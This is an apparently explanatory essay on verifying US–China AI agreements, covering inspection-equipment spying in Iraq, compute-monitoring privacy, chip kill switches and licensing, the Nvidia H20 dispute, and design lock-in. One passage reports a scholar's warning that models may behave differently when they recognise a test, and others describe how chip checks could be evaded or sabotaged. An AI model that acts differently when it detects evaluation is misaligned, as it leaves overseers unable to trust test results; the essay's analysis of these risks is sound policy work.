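AI is a difficult case for both conditions. Forbidden training can look much like ordinary commercial work, so inspectors need close access to machines that also hold some very valuable secrets. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the whole model, whereas an inspector who sees a missile does not leave with one. Training methods are also easy to take, because an engineer may be able to remember the main idea.

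Baker and colleagues consider weights and algorithms the most sensitive information developers would have to declare. They are less worried about declaring who owns which data centres. An enemy could use such a list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious, warning that disclosing even a data centre's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. The danger probably varies by site, because a rival's satellites can already find a huge commercial data centre but may miss a small cluster inside a military base.

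*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. This needs no new technology and is much cheaper to do before construction than afterwards. It would not help with AI that the armed forces train on their own bases. The nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

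Better instruments can also ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept it either. In the second round of talks, the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. It could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The sensor helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible, and it is a good precedent for developing AI verification devices before negotiators need them.

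The sensor was only part of the reason. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of the sensor is a check that releases only a yes or a no. A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to hold a model's weights. But a single answer can reveal a secret, such as that a country's best model cannot yet do something its rivals fear. Restricting the output also gives no protection if someone has hidden a second function in the device.

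### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries.

In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in the equipment, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999). The antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which were unrelated to UNSCOM's task. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. The White House and the State Department declined to comment.

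The US government did admit to a separate operation in which, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. It gave UNSCOM the material that concerned weapons and kept other material for itself. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cited newspaper reports that information from the inspection effort had helped the US choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

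The trade-off was especially severe in Iraq because the same institutions guarded both its illicit weapons and its regime, an overlap for which American officials blamed Iraq. Coe and Vaynman explain that the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Saddam had good reason to fear that inspectors' searches of his palaces, though justified, would show the CIA how to reach him there.

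Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October, months before the main spying reports appeared, so the reports did not stop the inspections, but they made them harder to restart. Springer noted that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and two heads of UNSCOM worried that the accusations would also make future agreements harder to verify. In March 1999, a UN panel concluded that Iraq still needed monitoring, which should be "if anything, more intrusive" than before, but that the UN should employ the inspectors itself wherever possible.

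In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry, describes UNMOVIC's main safeguard, which was that governments could give it intelligence but could not expect any in return. UNMOVIC also recruited more widely. By the Mail & Guardian's count, its 270 staff came from 44 countries, and only 27 were American.

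The reform was slow and set inspections back. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the United Nations (2000) acknowledged that knowledge had been lost during the long break in inspections. Iraq rejected the new arrangements. In a November 2002 resolution excerpted by USINFO (2002), the Security Council deplored the absence of any international monitoring in Iraq since December 1998.

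Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence agencies presumed that it was still hiding them, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if Iraq could have safely accepted full inspections. It is hard to know whether they are right, because the United States had already spent years trying to remove Saddam, and he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But the spying clearly damaged an inspection system that could have shown that Iraq no longer had active weapons programmes.

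UNSCOM was a UN body, so its case shows that putting a neutral organisation in charge of AI verification would not be enough to prevent spying if one country supplied and operated the equipment. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could hide functions for spying or sabotage in the network recorders and sensors proposed for data centres. They suggest that both sides use the same simple, public designs, and that the inspected country scan the devices and take some of them apart.

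A larger sample is more likely to include an altered device. Suppose an inspecting country supplies 1,000 devices and has secretly altered ten. If the inspected country takes 50 apart at random, its chance of finding an altered one is about 40%. If it takes 200 apart, the chance is about 89%. Both figures assume that its engineers always recognise an alteration. As a second defence, the inspected country could keep the checking computers in a shielded room, block radio signals and search people as they leave.

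One reply to these concerns is that states already spy on each other by other means. This is a fairly good answer for location checks, since a timed signal adds little to what satellites and informants can reveal about a large data centre. For workload checks it is a poor answer, because American intelligence agencies had many other ways to spy on Iraq and apparently still thought UNSCOM's equipment was worth altering.

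### Watching customers at home

An international agreement could also lead a government to learn more about its own companies. To promise that none of its companies will train a forbidden model, the American or Chinese government would need a way to find out what they were doing and the power to stop them. It could keep those powers after the agreement ended.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews objections that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register of who owns AI chips, and that close monitoring could infringe civil liberties or leak commercial secrets. How much anyone could learn depends on the data the tool collects.

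| Data | What it could reveal about a customer | Who usually has it already |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate location of chips | Which country they are in | Owner of the chips |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Size of the business, or an unannounced training run | Owner and any cloud provider |
| Power use and temperature over time | Busy periods, and perhaps whether the chips are training a model | Data-centre operator |
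| Traffic between chips | How the developer trains its models, and possibly the weights | Developer, and the operator if the traffic is not encrypted |
| Prompts and answers | What people ask an AI system and what it tells them | AI company, and sometimes its cloud provider |

Even simple usage records can reveal what a customer is doing. If 10,000 chips run for 60 days and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, they perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A chip maker with those records could guess, months before any announcement, that a customer had trained a large model. It could also see which customers were growing and which had idle chips, and use that when negotiating prices.

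Cloud providers already collect much of this information because they need to measure usage to bill their customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that airlines and banks already check their customers' identities to meet legal requirements. For location checks, this is a convincing reply to the worry about spying, since the operator learns less about a customer than the customer's cloud provider already knows.

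The argument is less convincing for workload monitoring, because who receives the data matters as much as what it contains. A cloud provider sees only its own customers' data and will lose business if it betrays them. A chip maker or government that collected the same data from every provider could monitor most of the industry. Companies that run their own data centres would also have to share information that no cloud provider has now.

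The most personal data would come from checks on AI systems that the public uses. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare usage data, including people's prompts and the model's replies. The checking system would process this data without showing it to the inspectors. If that protection failed, or a government ordered its removal, officials might be able to read people's conversations.

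Monitoring concentrates more power when the monitor can also refuse access to computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the notification scheme it describes could lead to licensing, under which only certified developers could rent large numbers of chips. A government could use licensing to stop a reckless company, but it could also shut out a political opponent or protect a favoured firm from competition. Countries with few chips would have little influence over the rules.

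However, power over advanced AI is already concentrated in a few companies and governments, and without verification they can use it with little outside scrutiny. If courts, legislatures and other countries also receive the results, monitoring could help them hold those companies and governments to account. If only a president or a chip maker receives the results, monitoring gives more power to someone who already has a great deal.

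Baker and colleagues would also check only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt nearly all universities and small businesses. This protection is useful, but officials could lower the threshold later, and might want to if more efficient algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models.

### A channel worth attacking

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argues that the Chip Security Act could make American chips less secure. The chips that smugglers want also run sensitive systems in the United States and allied countries. If hackers found a flaw in the chips' location mechanism, they could learn where governments, armed forces and companies keep their chips. They might also use the mechanism to disrupt or shut down the chips, and people could die if hospitals or safety systems had no backup. If the manufacturer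 fixed the flaw only in newer models, older chips would remain vulnerable for years.

The Center overstated one point in its response to an early version of the bill when it suggested that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That version required location checks, but it called only for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. The later clause on kill switches further weakens this objection.

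Location checks also have a good technical defense against this objection, because the operator needs no access to the chip's work. A hacker who took over the landmark servers would learn roughly where the chips were, which could matter a great deal for a military cluster. A hacker who stole a chip's key could fake its location. Neither attack would let the hacker read the chip's data or turn the chip off.

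Some risk remains because any software that handles outside messages may contain mistakes. A site that normally stays off the internet would also have to open a connection, unless it used the inspections or certifications the bill would allow instead.

The Center cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to listen. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The case shows that government assurances about security can be wrong. But because the flaw let users keep the government out rather than letting strangers listen in, it is better evidence that people will evade a mechanism than that hackers will take it over. Clipper also gave the government access to the content of messages, which a location check does not.

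Checks on workloads carry more risk because the devices handle more sensitive data. They could also improve security, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that much of the technology they need would also protect advanced models from theft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the flexHEG design that encrypts a model's weights so that only chosen chips can use them, which would make a stolen copy useless to a thief. This benefit depends on hardware protections that researchers have often broken in other products.

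Another advantage of off-chip devices is that they can be kept off the internet, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that an attacker could not easily reach many of them at once. Someone who wanted to sabotage a hundred data centres would have to get into each one or alter the devices before delivery.

### Why remote disabling is different

None of these replies works for remote disabling. Limiting the information that leaves a chip does not prevent harm from a command sent to it, and a hacker can stop a computation without being able to read it. States already try to break into each other's data centres, but they usually have to attack each one separately, whereas a working shutdown command could reach all of them.

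This danger already exists to some extent. Many chips will run only system software that the manufacturer has approved, so anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could write an update that disabled them. But owners can usually test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. An off command could not offer that safeguard without also giving smugglers an easy way to ignore it.

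The flexHEG design shows how hard it is to keep attackers from disabling chips. Petrie and colleagues would isolate the circuit that responds to tampering so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that the secure processor could block the chip unless it installed a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. If update deadlines were spread evenly across chips and owners waited until the last day, an attacker could stop about a tenth of the chips by taking the update service offline for nine days, without stealing any keys.

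Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest, makes a false command harder to send. With expiring licences, however, the same rule can make sabotage easier. Suppose five organisations hold keys and all five must approve each renewal. An attacker who disables one organisation can stop every renewal. If any three can approve, the attacker has to disable three. But a cheat then needs to bribe only three organisations, or steal their keys, to keep forbidden chips running.

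Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the inspected country issues its own licences and the other side only watches. This removes the foreign veto, but saboteurs could still attack the machines that issue the licences, so the country would need backups in very secure places.

Average losses are a poor guide to this risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone shuts down a million chips for ten days, and that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The shutdown would cost $480 million in lost rent, so the average loss would be $4.8 million a year, which a government might consider a reasonable price for better enforcement. But a hostile state with access to the system could wait to use it until a war began, when its opponent's armed forces, hospitals and power companies might all depend on the same chips.

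## Does early building make an agreement harder to reach?

Chinese officials can read the American bills, research papers and company announcements about verification, but they have to guess what the work is for. Supporters of early building hope Beijing will take it as a sign that the United States is preparing to accept limits on its own AI. Critics expect Beijing to see it as preparation for controlling China and lose interest in a deal.

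### Two readings of the same preparation

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) supports the hopeful reading, arguing that the two governments could overcome their fear of holding back alone without trusting each other. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks they need to agree on which warning signs should trigger a slowdown, but not on privacy, censorship or military AI. Wagman adds that cheating has to be risky enough that both governments are better off keeping the agreement.

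American leaders have voiced the same fear. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on verification, quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. On this view, a government that pays for verification tools is working to remove its own reason for refusing a deal.

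China might suspect American motives because many of these tools could also enforce US export controls. The United States would have good reason to build them even if it only wanted to keep China behind, so Beijing cannot tell from the tools alone whether Washington wants an agreement.

A short calculation shows when preparation should reassure. Let *m* be the chance, in China's eyes, that the United States wants a mutual agreement. Let *x* be the chance that such a United States would build a particular tool, and *y* the chance that a United States that wanted only control would build it. After seeing the tool, China should revise its estimate to

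(*m* × *x*) / [*m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *y*]

Suppose *m* is 30%. For a tracking feature in exported chips, *x* might be 50% and *y* 90%, which would lower China's estimate to 19%. If the United States instead invited Chinese engineers to test power meters in an American data centre, *x* might still be 50% but *y* only 10%, which would raise the estimate to 68%.

These numbers are made up, but whether the estimate rises or falls always depends on which of *x* and *y* is larger. Building a tool reassures Beijing only if a government determined to gain control would be less likely to build it than one that is not. The formula leaves out the builders' sincerity because Beijing cannot observe it.

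### The H20 dispute

The clearest evidence of how Beijing views such tools comes from 2025. On 9 May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to urge the government to explore using location features in advanced chips, as Transformer reported. The Trump administration also reversed an effective ban on selling China the H20, one of Nvidia's less advanced chips.

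On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. It asked the company to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and said US experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

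The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also included Representative Bill Foster's remark that much of the technology for tracking chips was already inside Nvidia's products, in *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025). Neither report mentions technical evidence that the H20 contained a hidden function. American supporters of location checks had stressed that the technology was ready, and the same claim became a reason for suspicion in Beijing.

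Nvidia replied on 5 August with a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said its chips had none of these and argued that they never should. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia also rejected the analogy with phones that owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

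Nvidia aimed the statement partly at Washington, where it was resisting the tracking bill, and warned that compulsory controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A seller's denial is weak evidence by itself, and Nvidia's distinction between hardware traps and optional software has become less convincing. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that foreign neoclouds, which rent out its chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement does not contradict the denial of kill switches, but foreign customers now have less reason to trust Nvidia's assurance that the software is optional.

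Nvidia's statement also compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to give the government access to encrypted communications. Later that summer, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, grouped the Chip Security Act with Clipper and PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. It also cited a Reuters report about tracking devices in products from Dell and Supermicro.

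The article overstated the bill by saying it included provisions for a remote kill switch. The bill did not require one, as Transformer pointed out, but it did order a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. A Chinese official who read the bill would still have found a threat, though a smaller one than state television described.

Beijing also acted on its suspicion. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using H20s, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest against using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

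### Approvals and protests in 2026

Over the following year, the US government became more willing to sell chips to China than the Chinese government was to let them in. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records listed them as "Approved, not shipped".

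In August 2026 Beijing approved its first imports of the more powerful H200, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries but had to keep most of their American-licensed allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that this mostly meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips.

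By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

China's official protests that month were more about unequal treatment than spying. On 3 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Financial Times story that Nvidia was requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not know the details but wanted cooperation to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, according to the Chinese business news report *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (每经网, 2026).

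Nine days later, Mao answered a question about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s despite US export controls. She again said she knew nothing about the case, but objected to the United States stretching the concept of national security and drawing up "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

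Nvidia's 30 November announcement about Fleet Intelligence seems to have drawn no official Chinese response in its first few days. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site, noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would begin. It also cautioned readers not to mistake the tool for a GPS locator inside the chip or a remote shutdown system. This account was much calmer than state television's coverage of a mere bill in 2025. But a few days of official silence prove little, especially since Beijing had protested in July when lawmakers moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill.

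### Security, industry or bargaining?

Fear of hidden functions probably explains some of this conduct, since the 2025 notices were strongest where a backdoor would do the most harm. But that fear doesn't explain the terms of the 2026 imports well. Tencent and ByteDance could have the chips as long as most of them stayed off the mainland, yet a secret shutdown function would work as well in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen.

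Industrial policy fits those terms better. Chinese chip makers need customers, and each H200 in a mainland data centre may be a sale they lost. Industrial policy also fits the timing of the summons. The regulator waited 83 days after Cotton introduced his bill and acted when Nvidia was about to start selling the H20 in China again, though there had been less to investigate while no H20s were on sale. Transformer had reported efforts to triple Chinese production of AI chips in 2026, and by that August James judged that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market.

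The commercial and security motives are hard to separate, because dependence on a foreign supplier is itself a security risk. AsiaOne linked the Hong Kong stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. An official could oppose that reliance in order to help Huawei, to keep Washington from being able to cut China off, or both.

There is less evidence that Beijing was holding the chips back to use in bargaining. Nvidia wanted to sell those 600,000 chips, so Xi might have been able to offer Trump their approval in Shenzhen two weeks later. But the AI results announced after the summit concerned military decisions and general guardrails, so Beijing does not appear to have used the chips this way.

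The tracking bill probably did not cause China's resistance to Nvidia's chips, but it gave the regulator a respectable public reason for it. Still, a government that has warned its own companies about tracking functions in American chips will find it awkward to accept similar functions in a treaty, even if it never fully believed the warning.

The dispute also did not stop the two governments from talking. They agreed to hold an AI dialogue less than ten months after the summons, and Beijing was the more eager to announce it. Nobody can know whether the talks would have come sooner or gone further without the dispute. The episode suggests that demands for tracking have not brought *p*<sub>1</sub> in the decision rule close to zero, but it cannot show that they left *p*<sub>1</sub> unchanged.

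### What Chinese-made chips would do to the checks

If China moves to its own chips, checks built into American chips lose value faster than the American share of China's chips falls. Suppose China has a million equally fast chips, 95% of them American with a working check inside and the other 50,000 Chinese with none. If a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips, China could do the whole run on the Chinese ones, and the checks on the American chips would detect nothing. If the American share fell to 60%, China would have enough unchecked chips for eight such runs.

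Chinese manufacturers could build checks into their own products, but Washington would have as little reason to trust a feature designed by Huawei as Beijing has to trust one designed by Nvidia. Off-chip devices avoid this problem because they do not depend on who made the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would use network taps to capture the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could check it later. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, but it is still only schematic, so nobody knows how well it would resist a determined attempt to cheat.

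Compulsory tracking could speed up the move away from American chips. This effect might matter less in China than in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where buyers can choose between American and Chinese chips and have less reason than Chinese buyers to favour Chinese ones.

If China made all its own chips, it would also have less to fear in negotiations. The United States could not track or disable Chinese data centres through Nvidia's products, so China would have less reason to see an American proposal for power meters as the first step towards a shutdown. Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could therefore make other kinds of inspection easier to discuss, even though it would make on-chip checks unworkable.

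### What Chinese officials and scholars have said in favour

China's leaders have often called for international rules on AI without endorsing inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

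These statements are compatible with verification but do not commit China to it. Xi's "technological monitoring" could easily mean Chinese regulators watching Chinese companies. The memo doesn't quote anyone accepting foreign checks on Chinese data centres, and the institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, had a strong reason to include such a quotation if one existed.

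Some Chinese scholars have gone further. The strongest support comes from Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, whose essay begins with a complaint. American institutions set most of the standards for dangerous AI, American companies build the models, and access to the most advanced ones follows political alliances more closely than safety records, according to Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Phrases like "frontier threshold" have in Dong's view become tools of industrial policy that lend export controls "a respectable name". (One could say much the same of the Chinese regulator's case against the H20.)

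Yet Dong concludes that the two countries should build verification tools now. Dong thinks "the order is wrong" in the usual plan of rebuilding trust before cooperating, since Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Dong proposes tests that outsiders can repeat, records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

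Most of Dong's proposals concern the safety of particular models, and the essay does not mention counting chips or inspecting data centres. But it is still a Chinese argument for building before an agreement, from someone who clearly distrusts American motives.

The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues is broader. The Safe AI Forum, an organisation that arranges international exchanges on AI safety, published it five days after the Shenzhen summit. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, and they describe three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI:

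- oversight-based verification, which would naturally include audits and inspections
- proof-based verification, where cryptographic evidence is the obvious example
- infrastructure-based verification, which looks to the computing equipment itself

The paper starts from what a government wants to achieve and turns it into claims that someone can check, without assuming that the answer must be a feature in a chip. It also discusses how to make research and development on these tools trustworthy to both countries. According to the paper, finding an arrangement acceptable to both will probably also require public authorities and people from industry. The paper calls for this work to begin in preparation for more capable AI, so it argues for early research but not for early deployment.

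It is uncertain how widely these scholars' views are shared in China. Dong, Xiao Qian and Lu Chuanying (a co-author of the Safe AI Forum paper) all contributed to a June 2026 collection by the AI project team at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Because they work together, their support is weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements. They may be testing ideas that officials are not ready to adopt, or they may be the people most interested in working with Americans.

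### Joint research as a way to build trust

Joint research would let each side learn how a tool works before being asked to accept it. If Chinese engineers help design a network recorder and try to defeat it, they don't have to rely on American promises about what it does. American engineers could also check it for Chinese tricks.

Unofficial contacts already exist. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and each has published three studies of AI terms, as Xiao and colleagues describe. These studies matter because two governments cannot verify a limit on "training" if they define the word differently. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the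 Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Companies are involved too. In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The visits and talks show that people on both sides are willing to meet, but talking about AI safety is a much smaller step than letting a foreign engineer attach a device to a server.

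Some Americans worry that closer technical work would help China catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but says even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. It says non-technical subjects, such as how each country manages risk, are safer to discuss. The Carnegie Endowment takes a middle position, suggesting that the countries share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, and leave more sensitive subjects to official talks.

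RAND's worry applies more to some verification tools than to others. Designing a better power meter doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. Recomputation is riskier because the partners might end up discussing how leading developers organise their training runs. They could avoid much of that by testing on old, openly published models, but they would learn less about whether the method works on the newest ones.

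Commercial caution may be as large an obstacle as national rivalry. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same city couldn't conclude such a deal, American and Chinese laboratories will probably need their governments' encouragement, or at least their permission, to do so.

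### How far the H20 objections carry over

In the H20 chip dispute, China complained about one country tracking, disabling or withholding chips that another country needed. Power meters installed in both countries' data centres would do none of those things. China would receive readings from American sites as well as supplying its own, and could take the meters apart before accepting them. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to tools it had helped to design, although it is good evidence about features that serve American export controls.

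Equal treatment would not by itself make either government comfortable with foreign equipment near its most valuable computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit what is possible before the technology does. It also does not settle how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement properly at home. China might welcome joint research but still refuse the inspections that the research made possible.

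Suspicion of export-enforcement tools could also spread to tools for verifying an agreement, because the same Americans often promote both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and the Institute for Progress, for example, both support enforcing export controls and preparing for an agreement. People can honestly support both, but a Chinese official who reads these proposals could reasonably conclude that a neutral-sounding research programme is the export-control programme under another name.

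American researchers could make that conclusion less likely by keeping the two programmes apart, with separate funders, published designs and no sharing of test data with export officials. These steps matter in the calculation above because a government that wanted only control would gain little from them. Testing the devices first in American data centres, with Chinese engineers present, would be a stronger signal because the United States would have to give up some secrecy. Beijing's response to an invitation to send engineers would also be much better evidence of its attitude to verification than its treatment of the H20, because accepting would involve some risk for China too.

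## Would early building lock in flawed designs?

Critics of early building worry about lock-in, in which people keep a design because replacing it has become too costly. They fear that the first verification tools will be the least tested, and that companies and governments will come to depend on them before anyone finds the faults. Even a tool that both governments helped to design could turn out to have a serious flaw after they installed it.

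David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve it, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose flaws they could notice quickly and correct cheaply.

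### How a chip feature gets stuck

Suppose manufacturers put a checking feature into every AI chip they sell from the start of 2028, and researchers find a serious flaw in it at the start of 2030. A corrected chip takes two years to reach the market. If chips last five years and sales are steady, 40% of the chips in use have the flaw when researchers find it, and 80% have it when the corrected chip goes on sale. The last flawed chips go out of use at the end of 2036.

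Fast sales growth would reduce the share of chips that are flawed, but not their number. If sales doubled every year, the flawed share would fall from 97% to 48% in the first year after the correction. But a cheat needs a certain number of flawed chips, whatever share of the total they make up.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, although whoever controls the updates can also change what the feature does. An update cannot change a circuit or a key permanently stored at the factory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the identity of Nvidia's data-centre chips as fused into the hardware, with trust depending on Nvidia's own keys. Verifiers can stop trusting a chip whose secret key has been copied, but an honest owner is then left with a working chip that can no longer prove anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's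 *Summary* of its verification work warns that the security in current chips isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

Laws and standards can also lock in flawed designs. If a law requires one method, a company with a better one has few customers until the legislature amends the law. The committee version of the Chip Security Act reduces this risk by letting exporters use inspections or certifications instead of timed signals. A treaty would be harder to correct than a national law, because every party would have to accept the change, and a country that had found a way to exploit the flaw could refuse.

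Companies that sell an approved method have reason to defend it. They may also employ many of the engineers who best understand its weaknesses, so a regulator could have trouble getting independent advice about when to replace it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls so well that nobody, including the police, could listen in. The US government worried that criminals would use it. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA) "hurriedly" designed an alternative that let the government listen in. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt this design, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices at over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model.

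The new device contained the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators who had intercepted the call could ask the agencies for the two halves, then decrypt the block and the conversation. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a block that looked valid.

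Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a sample card from the NSA and showed in 1994 that this last safeguard was too weak. A user could create a false block that the other chip would accept, and so keep the strong encryption while preventing government access. The safeguard was part of the chip's tamper-resistant hardware, so strengthening it would probably have required new chips.

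NIST, the US government's standards institute, replied that June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's estimate that the trick took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call. It added that government researchers had known that users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this. NIST also thought that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would use a different encryption product. That was probably a bigger problem for Clipper than Blaze's discovery.

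By 1996 Clipper was defunct. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of the policy's failure, lists four explanations from other scholars: the spread of cryptographic knowledge outside government, court challenges to the encryption rules, conflict with Congress, and companies' fear that the scheme would limit their growth abroad. It finds little research on how much each contributed. The flaw Blaze found embarrassed the government, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

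Clipper was a flawed early design, but it was never locked in. The government abandoned it within about three years, which was easy because only AT&T had built a full product around it and nobody had to buy one. A compulsory feature in Nvidia's chips would spread much further before anyone could abandon it, since many buyers have no equally good alternative.

The dispute may have had a more lasting effect on other technology. Blaze recalls that it preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were designing the foundations of the web. Export rules also discouraged companies from using strong encryption in their products. Blaze thinks people have lived with the resulting security, "or lack of security", ever since.

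### What researchers found in 2025

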